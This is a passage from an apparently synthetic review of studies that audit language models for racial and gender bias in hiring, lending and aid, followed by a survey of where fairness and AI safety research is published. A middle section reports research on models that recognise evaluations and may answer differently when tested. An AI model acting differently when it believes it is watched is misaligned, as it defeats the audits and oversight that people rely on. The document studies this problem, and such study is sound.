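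Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe, and combined them with names that suggested men and women of four racial groups to produce 600 appeals. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

| Compared with white claimants | Rated alone (points) | Ranked side by side (places) |
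|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 higher | No measurable difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 higher | 0.044 lower (could be chance) |
| Asian | 0.05 higher | 0.067 lower |

The same models therefore favoured Asian claimants in one format and penalised them in the other. Both effects are small. A penalty of 0.067 places is equivalent to an Asian claimant dropping one place in about one in 15 rankings.

In the money task, when the appeals in a prompt were identical except for the names, nearly every model gave each claimant the same amount. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each name a different story, and rotated the stories so that no group had better ones overall. Equal splits became rare, and the average gap between white claimants and other racial groups rose from $36 to $121.

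Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so random variation alone would produce a figure above zero. Using different stories probably adds to that variation. Even the larger gap is small compared with the effect of the reason people needed help. Claimants whose trouble came from outside events received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused it.

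### A test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal would also appear in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 invented applicants or patients in each field from *AgentFairBench* and gave them the same 40 names that Lukk had used. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests in all. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in sets of four.

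The researchers decided before collecting data that their main test would be whether the gap between Black and white job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. This meant they could not search through many comparisons and present the most striking one as the main result.

The reversal did not appear. The gap differed between the formats by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. However, that interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so this test alone cannot rule one out.

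They had also planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of three fields, four groups and three question formats. None was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A small rating advantage for Black applicants may still be real. It was 0.047 points in hiring (interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of what Lukk found, and similar in lending.

### Planted disparities and equivalence bounds

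An audit may find nothing because it isn't sensitive enough. To check whether theirs was, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis.

| Planted disparity | Measured disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger planted disparities. Its estimates for the smaller ones were close to the planted values but could not be distinguished from zero, and the effects that Lukk reported are all below 0.10. The test shows that the method can detect larger disparities, but not that it would detect effects as small as the ones in dispute.

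The researchers therefore also used equivalence tests. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are compatible with no difference, whereas an equivalence test checks whether they rule out a difference of a stated size. The auditor sets a margin and then looks at whether the whole 90% interval lies inside it. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.)

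For rankings, the margin was 0.067 places, the penalty Lukk had found for Asian claimants. The first 150 sets of job applicants gave too wide an interval, so the researchers added 600 more and disclosed that they had decided this after seeing the first result. Across all 750 sets, the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.008 places, with a 90% interval from about −0.036 to 0.052. Both ends are inside the margin, so the data exclude a penalty as large as the one Lukk found.

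The researchers did not extend the lending and triage rankings, which had standard errors of 0.047 and 0.083 places. Even if the measured gap had been zero, the 90% intervals would have reached 0.077 places in lending and 0.137 in triage, both beyond the margin. The smallest penalties the audit could reliably detect were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty of the published size in either field.

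The hiring result compares Black and white applicants, so it is weaker evidence about Asian applicants, the group that Lukk's models penalised. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants.

Unlike Lukk, who asked for a strict order, Vohra and Ravikiran also let models give tied ranks. They accept that forcing models to choose may have produced part of the reversal. Some of the rankings Lukk received had ties anyway, and restoring them to the analysis barely changed the Asian penalty, but that doesn't show what the models would have done if Lukk had allowed ties.

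Finally, Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original appeals to their own five models. Both effects were in the same direction as before, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may be specific to those appeals, though the study can't establish that or identify what about them would cause it.

### Why identical applications tie

Lukk suggested that models split money equally because they recognised that they were being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this idea with four kinds of candidate set. Later they showed each model its own request and asked it what the request was for, first as a multiple-choice question and then in the model's own words.

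| What differed between the four candidates | Sets tied | Called a fairness test (multiple choice) | Called a fairness test (own words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race suggested by the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race suggested by the name, and the application | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| The application only | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, including those that differed only in a hobby. This is evidence against Lukk's view that equal treatment was specific to race and gender, which was based on models seldom splitting money equally when claimants had different reasons for needing help. A hobby is a better control because it has no bearing on a job application, while a reason for needing help can justify a larger grant.

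The models were allowed to give equal ranks, and equal ranks were the sensible answer, so these ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. The models also described the hobby sets as fairness tests just as often. Recognition of the test and identical content therefore always occurred together, and the study can't separate their effects. An auditor who puts identical applications side by side and gets only ties learns very little about how the model would rank real candidates, who are never identical.

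The sets in the last row of the table contained no racial contrast, yet models called 74% of them fairness tests when that answer was on the list. The multiple-choice question evidently suggested the answer, so measuring recognition this way can overstate it. When models were given a single application and described the request in their own words, none called it a fairness test. This is reassuring for the many audits that send each version of an application separately.

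*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) let models decline to choose between two equally qualified candidates, but the models sometimes chose one anyway. They picked women more often than men and Black candidates more often than white ones.

### The order of candidates, and other effects of the audit

The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, in Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings. The largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.045 runs from −0.167 to 0.057, so the data don't establish which effect is larger, and the paper's title overstates the result.

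A larger study also found that order and gender had effects of similar size. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion or a mortgage. Across nearly 24,000 choices, models picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time and the woman 56.4% of the time. When the choice was whom to lay off or evict, order mattered much less, and models picked the man slightly more often (51.3%).

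Auditors can rotate the order in which applicants are listed so that it doesn't favour any group, but an employer may not think to do this. If a company listed applicants alphabetically, and surnames early in the alphabet were more common in one group, the order alone could give that group an advantage.

Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error in their own study. When they reworded the instructions, one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. Although the full study was balanced, this smaller part of it had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

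Auditors must also choose whether to record a model's probabilities or only its top answer. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options so that other software can act on the likeliest one. The models had to guess the sex of a child from a phrase that gave no clue. One model gave "girl" an average probability of 59% over "boy", but "girl" was its top answer in 89% of the cases where either was. Depending on which measure they record, auditors could describe the same model's preference as mild or extreme.

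Havinga recommends that auditors read a model's output in the same way as the application that will use it, including any confidence threshold. The makers of these models advise acting only on confident answers, but in a test with ambiguous questions about gender, such a threshold raised one model's share of stereotyped answers from 76% to 85%. The threshold removed many answers, including a larger proportion of the unstereotyped ones than of the stereotyped ones.

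### Whether models behave differently when tested

A model that recognises a test undermines an audit only if it answers differently as a result. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that making prompts resemble a bias test led six open models to use "they" more and "he" less. One change replaced a request for "the word" that came to mind with a request for "the gendered pronoun". Small changes of this kind to prompts from earlier studies often shifted the measured bias and sometimes reversed it. But the new wording also changes the question, so the results do not prove that the models had noticed a test.

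*Value Leakage* (2026) intervened more directly. It studied a different bias, the influence of models' own values on their answers, and began each prompt with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost every model. This suggests that the models had not been treating prompts without the note as tests, because if they had, adding it would have had little effect.

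*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. The two findings are compatible, because a note from the user may work as an instruction to be careful, whereas a model that notices a test on its own has no such instruction. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

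Measurements of evaluation awareness also depend on their design. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. The ranking of models could change depending on which model had written the ordinary transcripts, and a question that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, argues that researchers must specify which kind of awareness they measured.

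A model might also detect a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, though not perfectly. This shows that the internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use that information when they answer.

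### Whether a bias score predicts behaviour in use

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short tests of gender stereotypes about jobs with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. It applied the same kinds of measure to both. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was also the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance.

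For example, the middle-sized of three Llama 2 models had the best score on all three short tests. In the nine comparisons on writing tasks (three measures for each task), it came first only twice, fewer than the three times expected by chance. The writing tasks did not predict one another well either, so a realistic test of one use may not reveal much about another. The study covered only seven models, all now old, and one kind of bias.

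*Bias after Prompting* (2025) found a moderate to strong correlation between a model's biases before and after researchers adapted it with prompts, including prompts with worked examples. This appears to contradict Lum and colleagues' result, but they compared short tests with long pieces of writing, whereas *Bias after Prompting* compared performance on tasks such as answering questions and identifying whom a pronoun refers to. A bias may persist when the prompt changes and still be a poor guide to bias on a different task, so an employer should test a model on the job it will do.

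### Auditing how models treat their users

Most of the audits described so far test how a model judges a third person, such as a job applicant. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) proposes also testing how a model treats the person using it. If two people ask the same question about negotiating a salary, for instance, one might get a firm strategy and the other cautious suggestions. In the proposed method, called Situated Interaction Auditing, the auditor varies clues to the user's identity, such as a name, a dialect or a statement about religion, and compares the tone, content and quality of the replies.

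In a trial, the researchers asked three models for advice in Spanish and introduced the user with a name that Chileans associate with high or low social status. Most differences were small, but employment advice stood out. GPT-4o mini was more positive towards users with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations, and another model used as a grader rated its advice to them as more helpful. An older Qwen model was more positive towards users with low-status names, and a newer one showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers did not correct for testing many topics, models and measures, so these findings are best treated as tentative.

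Abeliuk and colleagues want future audits to draw on records of real conversations, along with information about the users. This would have several costs:

- Users would have to consent, and someone might be able to identify them from what they wrote.
- Long replies need a grader. In the trial, the AI grader's helpfulness scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's ratings, and the researchers checked this for just one of the three models.
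- Real users from different backgrounds phrase their questions differently, so an auditor might mistake the effect of the question for the effect of the person. Fixing the wording solves this but makes the test less realistic.
- Some differences are useful. A senior manager and a new graduate may need different career advice, and no current method reliably separates helpful adaptation from unfair treatment.

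The trial used invented prompts, so it avoided the problem of consent and left the difficulties of working with real conversations untested.

### Why a clean result does not clear a product

Vohra and Ravikiran warn against reading their audit's results as a certificate of fairness, though a company might cite those results as evidence that its hiring software is fair. The audit used names as the only sign of race and gender, and its short prompts gave no information about the employer. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), which tested models on edited CVs, also cautions that its results do not certify any model as fair for hiring.

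The best evidence for this caution comes from a study mentioned earlier, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which found bias once hiring prompts included realistic details. A description of the company's culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, could be enough to produce it. The models' written reasoning justified the biased decisions in neutral terms, so a manager who read it would not have noticed the bias.

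Removing names from CVs may not prevent bias either. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni group to anonymised CVs, models favoured candidates from historically Black universities. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that subtle cultural clues in anonymised CVs led models to rank candidates with Chinese or Caucasian backgrounds above those with Indian or Malay ones. Indian candidates did worst when models compared two CVs directly, and Malay women did worst when models scored CVs and drew up a shortlist.

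Realistic conditions do not always increase the measured bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before answering, the advantage for Black applicants nearly disappeared. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, cites a study of 30,384 evaluations that found almost no race or gender effect under controlled conditions. It also cites an audit of a complete public employment system, where overall equality between men and women could hide gaps by age, salary level and between combinations of groups. An auditor can't assume in advance that a short test will overstate or understate bias, and so needs to test the employer's own system with its real instructions and a realistic mix of applicants.

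### A checklist for reading an audit

- **Main test.** Did the auditors choose it before collecting data, and how many other comparisons did they make?
- **Sensitivity.** What is the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect? If the auditors planted disparities, were any as small as the effect in dispute?
- **Claims of no bias.** Is there an equivalence test with a stated margin, and does it cover the same group and task as the claim?
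- **Balance.** Did every group receive equally strong applications, including in any smaller sample that supports a separate finding?
- **Order and noise.** Did the auditors rotate the order of candidates? Did they ask identical questions twice to see how often the answer changed, as the audit of pain treatment did?
- **Visibility.** Did the model see near-identical candidates side by side? If so, ties reveal little about how it would treat different ones.
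- **Format.** Does the product rate, rank or choose in the same way as the test, with the same rules on ties? Does it act on probabilities or only on the top answer?
- **Identity.** Did the auditors signal group membership with a name, a direct statement, a dialect or something else? A result for one may not apply to the others.
- **Realism.** Did the auditors test the product itself, or only the model with a short prompt? Check the version, the language, the employer's instructions and whether the model could reason before answering.

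## What audit and fairness research studies, and where it is published

Most of the audits described so far tested American companies' products, usually in English. Literature reviews suggest this is typical, although each counted a different set of studies.

### Three reviews of audits

Bandy searched a database of scholarly papers for audits of algorithms used in public life, from search engines to police software, and ended up with 62. Bandy sorted them by the main problem each one looked for:

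- **Distortion** (29 studies) means giving people a skewed picture of the world, as when a search engine favours certain news outlets.
- **Discrimination** (21 studies) means treating people worse because of their race, age, gender or a similar trait.
- **Exploitation** means misusing people's work or personal information, and **misjudgement** means making wrong predictions or classifications. Together they account for the other 12 studies.

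The audits concentrated on search engines (25 studies), advertising (12) and recommendations (8). Few examined Twitter, TikTok or LinkedIn. Bandy wanted more audits of discrimination against people who belong to more than one group, such as Black women, and more code audits, since companies were publishing more of their algorithms.

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) extended Bandy's search to the end of 2024 and found 176 audits. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the societies that most behavioural science research has studied. The review includes only audits of online platforms that anyone can use, so it leaves out systems like COMPAS. The table compares both reviews with the one by Birhane and colleagues.

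| | Bandy | Urman and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 62 | 176 | 341 |
| Published | By 2021 | By the end of 2024 | 2018 to 2022 |
| Where they looked | Scholarly database, plus references | Scholarly database | Conference proceedings and two computing libraries |
| What they included | Algorithms in commercial or public use | Platforms that anyone can use | Audits of products, models and datasets, and papers about auditing |

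Of the 341 papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample of academic auditing research, only 95 appeared at FAccT and AIES, the two best-known ethics conferences. Another 137 came from four other conferences, including EAAMO and the World Wide Web Conference, and most of the rest came from other ACM proceedings. A review limited to FAccT and AIES would therefore miss over 70% of the sample.

Birhane and colleagues' sample also has gaps, because they did not search general science journals such as *Science*, where Obermeyer and colleagues published their study of the health algorithm, or economics and sociology journals, where many correspondence tests appear. None of the three reviews shows how many audits exist.

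### How often an audit changes anything

Birhane and colleagues looked for effects of audits such as a product recall or redesign, a new company policy, a ban or a new legal standard, and described them as fairly uncommon. The audits of face analysis were unusual because several companies responded with better products within months. An academic auditor has no power to make a company respond, and may move on to another project once the paper is published. Some effects also go unrecorded, because a company can fix a problem without crediting the person who found it.

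Another way to look for effects is to trace research into products. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, checked whether patents or public code referred to 1,747 papers on responsible AI. Only a small subset of the papers had been taken up in this way. Uptake took about a year for code and up to eight years for patents. (The figure of 1,747 says nothing about the size of the field, because the researchers simply kept the 1% of their 174,705 papers that best matched a list of keywords.)

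This is weak evidence about audits. Most of these papers were probably not audits, and an inventor can cite a fairness paper in a patent for a product that is no fairer as a result. An audit can also succeed without being mentioned in patents or code, for instance if a city stops using a system because of it.

### Countries, languages and groups

Urman and colleagues found that audits concentrated on a few platforms, on the United States and Western Europe, and on English-language content. Most auditors worked at institutions in the United States or a few European countries. Audits that compared groups of people mostly looked at a few traits, such as gender and race, and often reduced each to two categories.

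Results from one country may not hold in another, even if a platform runs the same software in both. A recommendation algorithm can only choose from what people have posted, so one that favours right-wing posts in the United States may behave differently in a country with six main parties. Results can also differ between languages, as the audit of emergency calls in English and Mandarin showed.

Searching only in English could have made the language skew look worse than it is. To check, Urman and colleagues looked for audits written in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Mandarin, and found none that had tested a system. So they probably missed few academic audits, but audits by journalists and campaigners who write in those languages would rarely appear in a scholarly database.

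Fairness research is similarly concentrated. In 2023, Ali Akbar Septiandri and colleagues analysed 128 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and reported that 84% relied entirely on people from Western countries, and 63% on people from the United States. In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Lenders and Oloo reviewed 1,570 papers from computer science and law and found an overwhelming focus on North America and Europe.

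Lenders and Oloo also found that most papers discussed fairness in general. The share that concentrated on a particular field, such as health or hiring, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. Lawyers were more likely than computer scientists to write about a particular field. A paper that only tested a new method on the COMPAS data did not count as a paper about criminal justice.

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of who writes this research. Of the 692 papers on AI bias it covers, 337 (48.7%) had a first author in the United States and 20 had one in India, the best represented of the poorer countries. The US share was 45% for papers on health and 58% for general papers on fairness.

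Shrestha and colleagues are most worried by the concentration in general work, because researchers elsewhere borrow its definitions and tests. An auditor in another country might, for example, adopt the American four-fifths rule without checking whether it suits local law. Where researchers are based doesn't prove that their definitions work badly abroad. Direct tests provide better evidence, such as the group's earlier work in Nepal, which found that language models can show bias in ways that tests developed elsewhere may miss.

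The US share may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers searched the FAccT proceedings as well as general databases. Only a comparison with machine learning research as a whole would show whether fairness research is unusually American.

### Safety papers overtake ethics papers

*Whose Safety?*, which Silva (2026) wrote with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, is the largest count of conference papers. Published in November 2026, it covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general, three cover language technology, and the others are FAccT, AIES and EAAMO.

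A language model read each title and abstract and labelled the paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. "Safety" meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and "ethics" meant studying or preventing harm to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. On a second reading, a related model dropped papers that covered the subject only as a side note.

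Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but the conferences grew too, so their share stayed between about 5% and 7%. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. The gap was wider at the machine learning and language conferences alone, where 6.4% of papers were about safety and 4.2% about ethics.

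The two kinds of paper also used different methods:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The last row represents roughly 200 ethics papers and nine safety papers that used an audit as a method. Auditing was the main subject of 178 ethics papers. Of these, 111 were about methods, tools or access, and only 67 mainly reported an audit.

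That figure of 67 is far below Birhane and colleagues' 341, but the two counts measure different things. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main subject, so they might have counted an audit of a hiring model as a paper on fairness. They also left out workshops and the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, where some audits of data appear. Birhane and colleagues covered more kinds of conference and included papers that only discuss auditing.

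### How the definitions affect the count

Silva and Oduro point out that their definitions were their main design decision. They defined safety narrowly, close to how leading AI companies define it in their safety policies. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work internally, counts as safety even when it studies a toy model, and it makes up 35% of the safety papers. Work on making an image classifier more robust counts as reliability.

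*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broader definition of safety that includes robustness. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers in both collections. They agreed with 81% of the "ethics" labels but only 27% of the "safety" labels, and classified most of the other "safety" papers as reliability or general machine learning.

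The choice of definition affects how the two fields compare. Over the whole period, Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, while Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers. Under the broader definition, safety might well have overtaken ethics before 2025. The rapid growth of safety research under the narrow definition is better supported, because it also appears in the first, looser round of labelling.

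Definitions also affect the findings about race. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in the abstract, and none named Black communities. But the rules classified research on social bias in language models as ethics unless the authors treated it mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the separation between safety and ethics therefore results partly from the definitions, and they add checks that do not use the labels.

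Of 254 papers focused on race, 245 described the harm in the language of ethics. This is a weaker check than where the papers were published, because "bias" and "fairness" count as ethics words and are the usual terms for the subject. FAccT, AIES and EAAMO published 55% of the papers focused on race but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

### The political argument

Silva and Oduro interpret these figures using the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he represented all humanity. In their view, AI safety repeats this mistake by classing some dangers as catastrophic and harm to Black people as "bias". They also cite work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the safety movement's ideas to eugenics.

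In these counts, safety papers seldom discuss race, but counting papers can't establish why. Safety researchers may attach too little importance to racism, as Silva and Oduro believe, or they may leave the subject to colleagues who specialise in it. Ethics kept its share of papers while safety grew, so the counts don't suggest that safety displaced ethics.

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers at the conferences were mainly about topics associated with catastrophic risk: controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Most of the others dealt with interpretability, attacks on models, or training models to behave as intended.

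Silva and Oduro make two observations that are useful even to readers who disagree with Wynter. Several studies found that tools meant to make language systems safer, such as filters for toxic language, harm people who write in African American English. The studies presented these results as ethics research, so the engineers who build the filters may never read them. Silva and Oduro also note that most leading developers' safety policies set no level of discrimination that would oblige the company to act, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do.

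### Co-authors in safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, used keywords to label each as safety, ethics or mixed, and linked any two people who had written a paper together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of links were within one field.

The method itself produces part of this result. Authors get their labels from their papers, and two linked authors share at least one paper, so they tend to have the same label even if nobody avoids the other field. The researchers tested significance by shuffling the labels at random, which doesn't correct for this. About half the authors in the network counted as mixed, although a single paper with keywords from both fields was enough for that.

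Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields, but their result mostly reflects a general feature of such networks, which is that a few people have a great many co-authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

A comparison of distances is more convincing. 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The divide is real, but these figures suggest it is moderate.

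### Problems that both fields study

Researchers who never write together may still be working on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, some of which came from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They found several shared problems, which the two fields tend to approach differently:

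| Problem | Ethics research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see how a model decides | Explanations that let people challenge a decision | Ways to understand, monitor and control the model |
| Benchmarks are unreliable | Whether tests capture fair outcomes | Whether tests reveal poor performance, misuse or dangerous abilities |
| Governance is weak | Who is liable or accountable | Whether a system stays reliable throughout its life |
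| Training data is secret | Consent, copyright and abusive content | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Conditions change after training | Whether a system stays fair | Whether it keeps working |

Audit researchers and AI safety researchers increasingly study misuse, such as tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and how to find out what people value and get a system to respect it. Auditors could benefit from this overlap, for example by using safety researchers' interpretability methods to look for the causes of a bias.

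Only the ethics papers involved affected people in design or studied how someone could appeal an automated decision. Research on removing knowledge from a trained model, or on monitoring a model's written reasoning, appeared mostly in the safety papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also asked whether safety and ethics papers engaged with each other's ideas, and classified 95.4% of them as "disengagement". They describe this category as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a language model assigned it from scores for how far each paper discussed and combined the two fields' concerns. A paper on reducing errors in image recognition may be in this category only because it had no reason to discuss the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 59 made a serious attempt to connect the fields and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to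 do so.

The researchers and the language model initially agreed only moderately on the scores. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers, so the final agreement is less independent than it looks. The finding about shared problems is more reliable because one of the researchers classified the papers by hand.

### What FAccT and NeurIPS ask for now

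FAccT (2026) reports that it received a record 985 submissions that year, up from 812 in 2025, and accepted 325. Evaluation was the main focus of 115 of these, the most of any area. This category includes work on metrics and on the social or environmental effects of computing as well as audits, so the number of audits can't be read from this figure.

FAccT also introduced a revision round in 2026. Reviewers accepted 109 papers outright and requested revisions to another 304, due within three and a half weeks. They accepted 216 of the revised papers, which made up two thirds of the final programme. The revision round could suit audits well, since three weeks is long enough to add a missing comparison or repeat a test on a newer version of a model. But some papers were rejected even after their authors had made every change the reviewers asked for.

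The FAccT 2027 call for papers keeps the revision round and lists audits first among the examples in its evaluation category. It welcomes work on AI safety that considers how people and institutions use a system. But it rules out papers that do not engage deeply with the social side of computing or that are "focused on purely hypothetical concerns".

NeurIPS has widened its datasets and benchmarks track and renamed it Evaluations and Datasets. In a post introducing the change, NeurIPS (2026) explains that disagreements in the field often come from differences in how researchers test models. Its definition of evaluation includes auditing. Under the call for papers, authors need not present a new model or beat earlier results, and negative results are welcome. A careful audit that finds no bias, like the one of pain treatment, should therefore have a better chance of acceptance than under a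 rule that rewards only new methods.

Even so, some audits fit the track better than others. Each paper should improve the field's understanding of evaluation, and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines list audits of datasets and of existing evaluations as types of contribution. A paper that simply audits one company's product would have to explain what other researchers can learn from it.

The track also has a new rule that will help people who audit data. NeurIPS (2026) requires anyone submitting a dataset to describe it in a standard machine-readable file, including its limitations and intended uses. Reviewers check whether the file covers known biases and sensitive personal information, and can recommend rejection if it is filled with placeholder text.

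### Venues, data, money and choice

The evidence suggests that some patterns in this research arise because conferences reject certain kinds of work, and others because of what researchers submit.

Venues' rules probably help keep safety and ethics research apart. Few papers on the internal workings of a model would meet FAccT's current requirement for deep engagement with society, and Silva and Oduro found only 63 safety papers at the three ethics venues in six years. But these rules can't explain why safety research grew so quickly elsewhere. The sharpest rise came in 2024, soon after chatbots became popular, at conferences that had published few safety papers in 2020. New technology, and the jobs and money that came with it, seem a more likely cause than a change in what reviewers would accept.

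Public attention also influences what researchers choose to study. Lenders and Oloo found that the number of papers on criminal risk scores increased after ProPublica's 2016 article on COMPAS, and that interest in hiring grew after the 2018 news about Amazon's recruitment tool. The timing is consistent with this influence, but researchers were also writing more about fairness in general during those years.

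It is harder to tell whether access to data explains the focus on Western countries. Urman and colleagues argue that it can't, because a researcher in any country can use Google or YouTube. This is a good argument about simple tests of what a platform shows people, but many audits also need outside records, and American records are often unusually open. ProPublica relied on Florida's public records law, Ali and colleagues on North Carolina's voter records, which include race, and Gaebler and colleagues on job applications from a Texas school district. An auditor in a country without such records could not easily copy these designs.

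The authors' location doesn't seem to fully explain the reliance on Western samples at FAccT. According to Urman and colleagues, 65% of the authors in the 2023 study worked in Western countries, but 84% of the papers used only Western samples. Some researchers outside the West must have studied Western people, perhaps because that data was easier to get or because they expected reviewers to prefer it.

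A conference can also exclude people by country. On the *2026 Conference* page, the NeurIPS organisers apologise for linking their handbook to a US sanctions tool that covered far more restrictions than the law required them to apply. They corrected the link and said they had never meant to limit participation beyond what the law required. American law can affect who takes part in an international conference like NeurIPS, even though it is meeting this year in Sydney and Paris as well as Atlanta.

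Funding is the least studied of these causes. Shrestha and colleagues found that Google contributed more authors to general fairness research than any other institution, but Carnegie Mellon University had the most first authors. This suggests that companies often join projects that academics lead, but it doesn't show who paid for the projects or chose their subjects.

Public funding in the United States has become less secure. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, began cancelling grants it considered out of line with its priorities, including grants on diversity and misinformation. These cuts came too late to explain the patterns of 2020 to 2024. Submissions to FAccT rose by 21% in the following year, but many will have come from other countries or from projects funded before the cuts, so any decline may take longer to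 appear.

Conferences would have to publish data on rejected papers to show how much reviewers filter. FAccT reported how many accepted papers belonged to each area, but not how many submissions did. About 35% of accepted papers were mainly about evaluation. Reviewers were favouring these papers if their share of submissions was much lower, but not if it was about the same.

Researchers can run another test by comparing the number of audits at NeurIPS before and after it introduced the new track. They would need to count audits across the whole conference, because NeurIPS expects the new track to take some papers that would once have gone to the main programme. A count that leaves out the new track, as Silva and Oduro's does, would show this move as a decline.
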